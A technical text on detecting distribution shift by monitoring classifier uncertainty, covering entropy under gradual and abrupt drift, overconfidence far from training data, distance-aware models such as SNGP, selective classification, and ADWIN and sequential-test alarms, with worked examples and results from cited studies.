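
A frozen model gives the same probabilities to the same input every time, so its average entropy over a batch depends only on the inputs in that batch, not on how quickly the data changed. During a slow shift, the operator can measure entropy along the way, and some of those readings may warn of a problem. An abrupt shift skips the intermediate readings, and the final one can look normal.

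### Entropy along the circle

Take again the two clusters with opposite labels that turn around a circle of radius 1 while a frozen model keeps its original boundary, a straight line through the center. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, so that its confidence rises with distance from the line. After a turn of angle $a$, it gives each cluster's true class a probability of

$$p = \sigma(4\cos a), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

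Here $\cos a$ is the cluster's signed distance from the line, which becomes negative once the cluster crosses it, and the factor 4 sets how steeply confidence rises.

| Turn | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0% |
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 120° | 0.88 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 150° | 0.97 | 0.20 | 100% |
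| 180° | 0.98 | 0.13 | 100% |

Suppose the clusters turn by 10° a week and the operator has set an alarm at an entropy of 0.3 bits. The alarm goes off in week 5, when every prediction is still right. The predictions become wrong in week 10, so the operator has five weeks to act. If nobody does, entropy peaks at 1 bit in week 9 and then falls. The alarm stops in week 14, and by week 18 entropy is back to 0.13 bits, although the model is wrong on every case. Someone who looked only at the latest reading would conclude that the problem had passed.

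A jump of 180° between two checks gives no warning. A jump of 120° raises entropy to 0.53 bits, but entropy is the same at 60°, where the model makes no errors. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 12% at both angles. With two possible answers, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so this estimate can't exceed 50%, even when the true error rate is higher.

The length of the warning also depends on how steep the model is. When a straight line separates the training classes perfectly, a larger factor in front of $\cos a$ always improves a logistic regression's fit to the labels, so training makes the factor very large unless something penalizes large weights. With a factor of 20 instead of 4, entropy is close to zero at 60°, 0.20 bits at 80°, 1 bit at 90° and 0.20 bits again at 100°. An operator who checks every two weeks would read the same 0.20 bits in weeks 8 and 10, although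 the error rate had gone from 0% to 100%.

Moving the clusters around the circle causes confident errors in two ways. At 180°, the inputs occupy exactly the same positions as at the start, but their labels have changed. At 120°, the clusters are in new places, on the side of the line where the model learned the other class. Moving the clusters away from the center as well adds a further cause. At 120° and twice the original radius, they are twice as far from the line, so the model is wrong with a confidence of 0.98 instead of 0.88.

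### When labels change and inputs don't

Solozobov's fraud experiment compares this case with shifts that do change the inputs. The data are 590,540 real online transactions from 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days, froze it, and altered the five following 30-day windows in three ways:

- For covariate shift, random noise went into three of the input features, with more noise in each window, and the labels stayed the same.
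- For mixed drift, somewhat less noise went into the features and some of the labels changed too.
- For concept drift, a growing share of the frauds became "legitimate", until only 0.2% of transactions in the last window counted as fraud. The inputs stayed the same.

Three monitors tracked the model's output scores, its inputs and its uncertainty, and Solozobov combined them into an overall score. A shift counted as detected if that score differed by more than 0.05 from its value in the same window without the shift. Only the concept drift went undetected.

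The uncertainty monitor contributed little to the successes. Each monitor's reading runs from 1, for no change since the first month, down to 0. Under covariate shift the input monitor fell to 0 in the first window, but the uncertainty monitor hardly moved until the last one:

| Uncertainty reading | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.722 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.576 |
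| Covariate shift | 0.717 | 0.593 | 0.637 | 0.580 | 0.397 |
| Mixed drift | 0.720 | 0.607 | 0.661 | 0.615 | 0.472 |
| Concept drift | 0.722 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.576 |

An operator can compare this month's uncertainty only with readings from other months, because there is no unaltered copy of this month's transactions. On the original data, uncertainty ranged from 0.576 to 0.722. Under covariate shift and mixed drift, it stayed within that range in four out of five windows, so someone watching uncertainty alone would probably have noticed nothing for four months.

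The readings under concept drift had to be identical, because the same frozen model was processing the same inputs. The experiment measures how much damage can go unnoticed. In the last window, the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, was 0.008 instead of 0.142. The error rate changed much less, by at most about 3.2 percentage points, because relabelling affected only about 3.2% of that window's transactions. It may even have fallen, since every missed fraud that was relabelled "legitimate" turned a wrong prediction into a right one.

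Solozobov presents the relabelling as a model of fraudsters evading detection. This is odd, because evasion adds frauds that look like legitimate payments, whereas the relabelling removes frauds. The monitors would have missed a change in either direction, though, as long as the inputs stayed the same. The speed wouldn't have mattered either, since this change built up over five months. Solozobov adds that the smoothness assumption behind Koebler and colleagues' matching method also fails under abrupt concept drift.

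### When inputs land among another class

A model can confidently assign a new input to the wrong class even when the input looks little like that class. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes one reason, *feature collapse*. A network trained to tell classes apart needs only the information that separates them, so it may discard the rest, including whatever would have shown that an input is new.

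Suppose an inspection model in a factory recognizes scratched parts by a thin dark line, and a new supplier's parts have a dark seam in the same place. A person would see that the seam is straight and identical on every part. But if the model has discarded those details, its internal features are the same for a seam as for a scratch, and it rejects every good part from the new supplier with high confidence. No score computed from those features can distinguish seams from scratches.

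Something similar may happen in models that classify satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image networks on four classification datasets, with a simple classifier on top of each network. Eight networks had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. The researchers trained the classifiers on clean images, then tested them on images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean images, the satellite-trained and photograph-trained networks were about equally accurate and well calibrated. Under every kind of corruption, the satellite-trained networks became more overconfident.

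The satellite-trained networks' internal features also moved less. On a measure of how well the arrangement of the images in feature space survives corruption, where 1 means no change, these networks averaged 0.82 and those trained on photographs averaged 0.61. The researchers also compared the model's confidence on each image with how far that image's features had moved. For the networks trained on photographs, confidence tended to be lower when the features had moved further, but the correlation was weak (−0.17). For the satellite-trained networks, it was close to zero (−0.07).

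They then counted the images whose features had moved by more than the median distance and which the model got wrong with a confidence above 0.9. These made up 9.9% of all test images (14% for the satellite-trained networks and 6% for the others). Only half of the images moved by more than the median, so about one in five of those was a confident error.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training on satellite images favors features that don't respond to disturbances, so the classifier never receives the change that would lower its confidence. Their evidence is only a correlation across 15 networks, which also differ in size and design. The features of one satellite-trained network, Panopticon, hardly moved (0.79), yet it had the smallest share of confident errors, at 3%.

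### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks become more confident as inputs move further from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. These units are among the most common in deep learning.

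A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores are linear. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$ for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose score rises fastest. The model's confidence in it is

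$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} \exp\bigl(\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)} .$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks toward zero as $\alpha$ grows and the confidence approaches 1. For example, if there are two classes and their scores differ only in slope, by 0.5, the confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$. The proof excludes directions in which two classes' scores tie for the fastest rise. These directions are vanishingly rare unless two classes have the same slopes throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

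Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. Dividing the scores by a constant only increases how far the input has to move to reach the same confidence.

The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, such as incomes and payment amounts. Logistic regression behaves the same way, but models built from decision trees don't, because their output stops changing once an input has passed the last split. The effect also occurs with images, even though pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the networks still gave nearly all of these images a confidence above 95%.

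They also tried to fix the problem by adding noise images to the training data and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. A stronger version searches around each noise image for the variant that the network classifies most confidently, and trains on that. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.26 on house numbers, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary network, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. On photographs of other animals and objects, though, its confidence stayed at 0.76. The training helped with inputs that look nothing like the original data but not with those that somewhat resemble it, which are probably more common after a shift.

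### Distance-aware models

Radial basis function networks, an older type of model, avoid this problem. They compute class scores from functions that are centered on the training points and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues show that, far enough from all the training points, such a network gives every class about the same probability. But these networks are hard to use on complex data like images, where distances between raw inputs mean little. Distance-aware models are designed to get the same behavior from a modern deep network.

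Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), a much-tested method, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) and developed it further in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). They argue that a model can have the best possible worst-case uncertainty only if it can measure how far an input is from the training data. SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary network.

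The first change, spectral normalization, is meant to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch distances. It works in networks whose layers add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so that $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $c$, with $c$ below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x - x'\| .$$

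The left-hand inequality means that a layer can't map two different inputs to the same features. The right-hand one means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the features. This smoothness of the features neither implies nor follows from Koebler and colleagues' condition, which concerns the labels. Both guarantees weaken quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, distances could still shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58.

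The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which gives each score both a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. The variance grows as the features move away from those of the training data. For two classes, a standard approximation turns them into a probability of

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

With a mean score of 4, raising the variance from zero to 20 lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.79 and raises entropy from 0.13 to 0.74 bits.

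A distance-aware model wouldn't help much on the circle. The distance to the nearest training cluster is 1.00 after a turn of 60°, 1.41 at 90°, 1.00 again at 120°, and zero at 180°, where the clusters land on the training data. The model would give a stronger warning in the middle of the turn, but the warning would be the same at 60° and 120°, and at 180° the model would be as confidently wrong as the logistic regression. Distance awareness is useful against confidence that grows with distance from the training data, because the variance grows too.

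Tests of these models have given mixed results. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods. According to the survey, SNGP matches an ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than one ordinary prediction. But because SNGP uses only one network, it can't capture how differently a second network might have turned out.

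Postels and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion after testing SNGP and several related methods on increasingly corrupted images and on real and simulated street scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to the model's performance as the corruption increased. (The paper calls this link between uncertainty and performance "calibration", which is not the usual meaning.) SNGP was the only method of its kind that consistently beat the plain entropy of an ordinary network, and ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did best. Postels and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs, unlike predicting errors, needs no information about the model.

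Smaller tests point to the same limits:

- *Density-Softmax* (2023), which proposes a rival method, compares several models on simple artificial data. SNGP was the only existing method whose uncertainty rose away from the training data, but it still reported zero uncertainty for about half of the unfamiliar points.
- In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), adding spectral normalization and the layer structure it needs to a small image network helped its ensembles detect very different images. For one of them, the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.628, which is still not far above chance. The gain on more similar images was modest.
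- *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares uncertainty with how much worse a prediction is than the best one possible. The correlation was 0.65 for a version of SNGP and 0.38 for a method that also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but doesn't use spectral normalization.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports a clearer success. After training on images of white blood cells or of protein deposits called amyloid plaques, SNGP gave higher entropy on images from other datasets than on familiar ones.

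A Gaussian process may not be enough on its own. When Ovadia and colleagues used one as the last layer of an ordinary network, it did no better than the other methods that changed only that layer. Lehmann and colleagues put one on top of their frozen satellite-image networks. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. They had to use a linear version because a more flexible one gave unstable results. Neither group constrained the features to preserve distances between inputs, and the last layer can't restore a distance that earlier layers have lost.

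### Holding back the uncertain cases

Some systems answer only when the model is confident and pass the other cases to a person. This limits the damage from a shift only if the errors are among the cases held back. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far such systems fall short of the ideal. If a model would be right on a share $a$ of all cases, and it answers only a share $c$ of them, the best possible accuracy on the answered cases is

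$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

A model with 80% accuracy could be right every time it answered if it held back exactly the 20% of cases it gets wrong. If it held back only 10%, its accuracy on the rest could be at most 0.80/0.90, or 89%. The gap between this ideal and the actual accuracy shows how many errors the model ranks above correct answers.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, which they sheared, rotated and shifted. They also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a cancer-detection task where the test images came from a different hospital from the training images. The gap widened as the shift got stronger, and the models became confidently wrong. Some widening would occur even if confidence ranked the errors as well as before, because there are more errors to misplace. The size of the gap therefore overstates how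 much the ranking deteriorates.

Recalibration doesn't close the gap. If a system answers only the 80% of cases it is most confident about, it will answer the same 80% after any correction that keeps the cases in the same order. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging their outputs reorders the cases. Rabanser and Papernot tested the ensembles on familiar images, so the results don't show that ensembles would close the gap after a shift.

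The satellite-image study tested the same idea by holding back the 10% of images the model was least confident about. On clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As cloud and sensor noise increased, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few networks holding images back slightly lowered accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a system can't avoid confident errors by deferring the cases it is least sure of.

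Part of that decline occurs because lower accuracy limits the possible gain. Under the heaviest cloud, which covers nearly the whole image, average accuracy was only 0.15. Even a perfect ranking could have raised it only to 0.15/0.90, or 0.167, so a gain near zero is little evidence of how good the ranking was. The largest possible gain was under four percentage points at the middle severity, where accuracy was 0.34, and more than nine on clean images, where accuracy was 0.84.

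The other measure averages the gap between the actual and ideal results over every possible share of answered cases, so it doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Under cloud it rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle severity and 0.201 at the highest. This measure too rises partly because there are more errors, but the size of the increase, together with the 9.9% of images that were confident errors, makes it unlikely that confidence was still a reliable filter. To catch those errors, a system would have had to hold back predictions with a confidence above 0.9, which are usually right on clean data.

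### Shifts on which confidence still helps

Some shifts do lower a model's confidence. Hein and colleagues found that the ordinary networks they used as a baseline were usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The table gives average confidence and the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones by confidence alone. The ranges cover several collections of unfamiliar images.

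| Training images | Confidence on familiar images | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.88–1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.94–0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.85–0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.69–0.74 |

An operator watching average confidence would have noticed all of these abrupt changes, but the drop in confidence can understate the rise in errors. When the network trained on house numbers classifies photographs of animals and vehicles, every answer is wrong, although its average confidence of 0.73 implies an error rate of only 27%. Ensembles may do somewhat better, since Ovadia and colleagues found that theirs had consistently high entropy on unfamiliar data.

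Entropy also tends to rise in models that answer questions about images. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 such models 849 multiple-choice questions, each first with a clean image and then with 95 corrupted versions of it (19 kinds of corruption at five severities). They measured entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the options are equally likely.

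| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the corrupted image | Share of cases | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.029 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 |

Entropy rose most in cases where a right answer turned wrong, which is the pattern that uncertainty monitoring relies on. The average over all cases rose much less, by 0.03, while accuracy fell by about seven percentage points.

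The model was still confident in many of its new wrong answers. Another of Sui and colleagues' measures implies that its confidence in the original right answer and its confidence in the later wrong one added up to about 1.68 on average. Confidence can't exceed 1, so confidence in the wrong answers must have averaged at least about 0.68. In some cases entropy fell as the answer became wrong, which Sui and colleagues call "erroneous overconfidence". They chose questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption, so neither the share of new errors nor the size of the changes is typical of ordinary use.

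In the satellite-image study, confidence matched accuracy more closely under motion blur than under cloud or noise. At the middle severity of blur, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.66, but 13 of the 16 networks still had a calibration error below 0.2. Under cloud of the same severity, only one or a few did. Blur removes the fine detail that separates similar classes, so it may move many images toward the model's boundary but not far past it, like the clusters at 60°.

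## Setting an alarm on rising uncertainty

Average entropy varies from week to week even when nothing has changed, because each week's inputs are a different sample. An operator therefore needs a rule for how large a rise triggers an alarm. If the threshold is too high, the alarm comes late or not at all, but a low threshold will often make people collect labels unnecessarily.

### Comparing an older and a newer window

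A change detector reads a stream of numbers and signals when their average has changed. The detector most often used on uncertainty is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN adjusts the length of its window to the data, so the user doesn't have to guess how fast changes will come, as they would with a fixed window.

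ADWIN adds each new value to a window of recent ones, then tries different places to cut the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold at any cut, it signals a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}, \qquad n = n_0 + n_1 .$$

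The user chooses $\delta$, which limits false alarms. If the true average hasn't changed, the probability of a signal at any one step is at most $\delta$.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 old entropy values and 200 new ones from a fraud model, and $\delta$ is 0.002, a common default. Then $m$ is about 167, the logarithm is 14.7, and the threshold is 0.21 bits. If the old values average 0.14 bits, the average can rise to nearly 0.35 without setting off the alarm. For a calibrated model that is equally confident in every prediction, this rise means that confidence has fallen from 0.98 to about 0.934 and the error rate has risen from 2% to about 6.6%.

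This threshold allows for the most variable data possible. Bifet and Gavaldà also give one that uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the values in the window:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta} .$$

With a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the threshold in the example falls to 0.14 bits. The table gives both versions for other window sizes.

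| Old values | New values | Threshold (bits) | Threshold using the variance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The threshold depends mostly on the smaller part of the window, so a long history barely helps while new data are scarce. Small rises also take disproportionately long to detect. With 1,000 old values and the first formula, a sudden rise of 0.2 bits crosses the threshold after about 225 new predictions, and a rise of 0.1 bits after about 4,200. Chance can make the measured difference smaller than the true one, so ADWIN guarantees detection with probability at least $1-\delta$ only when the rise is more than twice the threshold.

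With $K > 2$ possible answers, entropy can exceed 1 bit, so the operator should divide it by its maximum, $\log_2 K$, before using these formulas. ADWIN also signals when entropy falls, which may mean that the cases have become easier or that the model is making confident errors. After a signal, the more recent values become the baseline, so if nobody retrains the model, the alarm stays silent while uncertainty remains high, even if the errors continue.

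### An entropy alarm on synthetic and real data

Baier and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate a neural network's uncertainty, which they feed to ADWIN. For classification, the uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities averaged over 50 runs. For regression, it is the variance of the predictions over 100 runs. When ADWIN signals a change, they obtain labels for the most recent 1% of the stream and retrain the network on these cases and the original training data. Their results therefore measure the combined effect of the alarm and the retraining.

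Baier and colleagues train the network on the first 5% of each stream. They use the next 10% to tune ADWIN's sensitivity so that it signals one change there, and they use 0.002 if it signals none. They describe this setting as the difference in averages that triggers an alarm, but in ADWIN it is $\delta$, which affects that difference only through a logarithm.

They first tested the alarm on two synthetic datasets, Friedman (regression) and Mixed (classification). Only some of the changes in these data affected the labels. They compared the alarm with KSWIN, a detector that tests each input feature separately for a change in its distribution. The table gives the average number of observations between a harmful change and the alarm.

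| Data | Alarm on | Average delay | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Uncertainty | 132.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Friedman | Inputs | 65.7 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | Uncertainty | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | Inputs | 50.3 | 11 | 0 |

The uncertainty alarm did not go off for any of the harmless changes, but it took two to five times as long to detect the harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what labels cost, since each of the 28 false alarms would have triggered a round of labelling. The test was small, with only three harmful changes in the Friedman data. It was also easy for both detectors, because the researchers had tuned them on a stretch of data containing a known change and had produced even the harmful changes by altering the features.

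Nobody knows exactly when the data changed in the ten real streams, so Baier and colleagues compared how well the model predicted overall. They retrained it the same number of times under each strategy, either at the uncertainty alarms, at random times, at even intervals, or at the strongest input alarms. Retraining at the uncertainty alarms gave the best result on nine streams and tied with the input alarms on the tenth, a series of webcam images of Venice. On bicycle rentals in Washington, five retrainings at the uncertainty alarms cut the typical prediction error from 171 rentals an hour to 130, while five at even intervals cut it to 145. On network-intrusion data, 20 retrainings at the uncertainty alarms worked nearly as well as retraining at every input alarm, which took 345 retrainings.

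Four of the streams contain optical sensor recordings of flying insects, which a model had to classify by species. The experimenters varied the temperature, which changed the readings. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes and is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for guessing. The last column shows the results of running ADWIN on the actual errors, which requires every label.

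| Temperature change | No retraining | Even intervals | Uncertainty alarm | Error alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five abrupt jumps | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| Slow rise | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.251 |
| Slow cycles with abrupt jumps | 0.292 | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| Repeated slow rises | 0.114 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.239 |

The alarm's timing mattered most when the changes were abrupt. On the first stream, retraining at even intervals achieved only about a third of the improvement that the alarm did. On the other three it achieved more than 80%, so most of the benefit there came from retraining, regardless of when it happened. The abrupt changes must have affected the network's uncertainty, since retraining at the alarms worked well on the first stream. They evidently didn't move the readings cleanly into another species' region, where the model would have stayed confident.

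Baier and colleagues also sorted the predictions in nine of the ten real streams by uncertainty and found that the most uncertain tenth was the least accurate. This shows only that uncertainty ranks predictions by accuracy within a stream, though they take it as confirmation that uncertainty can stand in for the error rate. Their detector also misses changes that leave the inputs the same, which Tan and colleagues point out is true of every detector that works without labels.

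### Five scores, one alarm

Dropout may not have been the best choice of score, so *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with four others on seven of the same streams, running each experiment five times. The others were the plain entropy of a single network, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG and ASH. SWAG samples many networks from a distribution fitted to the weights a network passed through during training. ASH switches off the weakest signals in a late layer of a single network.

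The five scores gave almost the same results. Averaged over the seven streams, the Matthews correlation with retraining at the alarms ranged only from 0.417 for the ensemble to 0.426 for SWAG. Plain entropy reached 0.423 in less than half the ensemble's computing time. SWAG was much better calibrated than the others on six of the streams, but its alarms weren't noticeably better. A detector compares the model's uncertainty with its earlier values, so a model that is always ten points too confident can still trigger the alarm at the right time, even though an error estimate based on its average confidence would be ten points too low.

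Winter and colleagues then checked whether the alarms came at useful times by giving SWAG the same number of retrainings at even intervals.

| Stream | At SWAG's alarms | At even intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.460 | 0.387 |
| Electricity prices | 0.419 | 0.346 |
| Webcam images | 0.540 | 0.555 |
| Insects, abrupt jumps | 0.514 | 0.459 |
| Insects, slow rise | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Insects, slow cycles with jumps | 0.445 | 0.483 |
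| Insects, repeated slow rises | 0.302 | 0.344 |

The SWAG alarm did clearly better than retraining at even intervals on three streams, including the one with only abrupt jumps, and clearly worse on two, both with repeated slow changes. One of the two worse results may be specific to SWAG, since alarms from the other four scores reached between 0.518 and 0.531 on that stream, which had slow cycles and jumps. On the stream with repeated slow rises, though, retraining at even intervals beat the alarms from all five scores. An operator whose data change slowly and regularly could start with a fixed retraining schedule and add an alarm for sudden changes.

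An alarm in real use would probably do somewhat worse. Winter and colleagues varied ADWIN's sensitivity between streams, from 0.1 down to $10^{-20}$. With 1,000 old and 200 new values, the first formula gives thresholds of 0.18 and 0.40 bits for these two sensitivities. The researchers also chose settings such as the number of dropout runs by comparing accuracy on the same streams, which an operator without labels can't do.

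### What "early" means

An "early warning" from uncertainty can mean an alarm that comes before the labels arrive or one that comes before errors increase. The first is much easier to achieve. Suppose a lender scores 50 applications a day, learns the outcomes 90 days later, and sees entropy jump by 0.2 bits. ADWIN detects the jump after about 225 applications, or four and a half days. The first labels from after the jump arrive on day 90, so the alarm comes before them even if errors rose on the first day.

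How useful an alarm on rising uncertainty is depends on which labels arrive and when. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes deployments by whether labels arrive immediately, late or never, and by whether all or only some of them arrive. An operator can track errors directly if labels arrive immediately, but can't check whether the alarm was right if they never arrive.

An alarm can precede the errors only if the data pass through a region where the model is uncertain but still right. The clusters on the circle did this when they turned slowly, and the alarm came five weeks before the first mistake. When the data jump, uncertainty and errors change on the same prediction, and any detector that averages over a window raises its alarm later. Baier and colleagues measured delays on synthetic data from the harmful change itself, so their results show that the alarm can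 be early only in the first sense.

Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model's predicted probabilities change before its error rate does. Their index is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so it requires labels. They support the claim with two theorems about two windows of data.

According to the first theorem, if the histograms of the index are identical in both windows, the error rates are equal too. The proof puts all the correct predictions in a bin of their own, so the error rate is one minus the share of predictions in that bin:

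$$\text{error rate} = 1 - \frac{|B_{\text{correct}}|}{n} .$$

Two identical histograms have the same share in that bin, so the result follows immediately, however the remaining bins sort the wrong predictions. The separate bin is necessary because, with three or more possible answers, the index alone doesn't determine whether a prediction is right. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.45 and two others 0.30 and 0.25, its prediction is right and the index is 0.55. If it instead gives one of the others 0.55, the index is the same but the prediction is wrong.

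Lu and colleagues' second theorem is that the index can change while the error rate stays the same. They prove it with an example of two windows. In the first, half the predictions have an index above 0.9 and half have an index of 0.1 or less. In the second, half have an index between 0.8 and 0.9 and half have an index between 0.1 and 0.2. In each window, half the predictions are wrong. Neither theorem establishes whether the index or the error rate changes first.

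The first theorem doesn't hold for entropy. Suppose a two-answer model makes every prediction at 0.9 confidence and is always right in one window and always wrong in the next. The index rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but entropy stays at 0.47 bits. The second theorem does hold for entropy, because in the example for that theorem, predictions are less confident in the second window than in the first. This is a problem for operators because entropy can set off an alarm when errors haven't increased.

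Lu and colleagues compared accuracy after retraining, with labels for every prediction. They didn't measure how early the alarm comes either. Their detector had the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons with older detectors when the model also kept learning between alarms, and in 15 of 24 when it didn't. They ran it at three thresholds and counted a win at any of them. The index may therefore be a more sensitive signal than the error rate once labels have arrived.

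### Checking again and again

An operator who runs a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on independent data every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. ADWIN's $\delta$ also applies to each step separately. A *sequential test* instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator runs the test.

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes a sequential test for entropy that works like a series of bets. The operator first records the model's entropy on unlabelled source data, then converts each new entropy value into its rank $u$ among these, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with one unit of toy money and bets that they won't:

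$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} b(u_i), \qquad \int_0^1 b(u)\,du = 1 .$$

The condition on $b$ makes the bets fair, so without a change the money isn't expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm would set the alarm at 20 units.

The bet $b(u) = 0.5 + u$ pays off when entropy is high. If, after a change, the lowest fifth of the old entropy values no longer occurs and the ranks spread evenly over the rest, the money grows by about 7.5% per prediction and typically reaches 20 units after about 40 predictions. While the data are not changing, however, this fixed bet slowly loses money, and these losses must be recovered after a change, so a practical test adjusts its bets as it goes.

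This controls false alarms about entropy, not about errors. The test counts an alarm as correct if entropy has changed, even if the error rate hasn't. Podkopaev and Ramdas make a similar criticism in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They examined conformal test martingales, betting tests that rank each new value among those already seen in deployment. Such a test can't detect a shift that was there from the start, because it has no values from before the shift to compare with. When the shift came a little later and cut accuracy by more than 10%, the test detected it in only a small fraction of 50 simulated runs.

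Podkopaev and Ramdas test the errors directly. They compute a lower bound on the average error since deployment that holds at all times with high probability, and raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a tolerance. The guarantee requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the test needs the true label for every prediction. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines labels with predictions for the same purpose, with the same kind of control over false alarms.

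### An alarm on predicted errors

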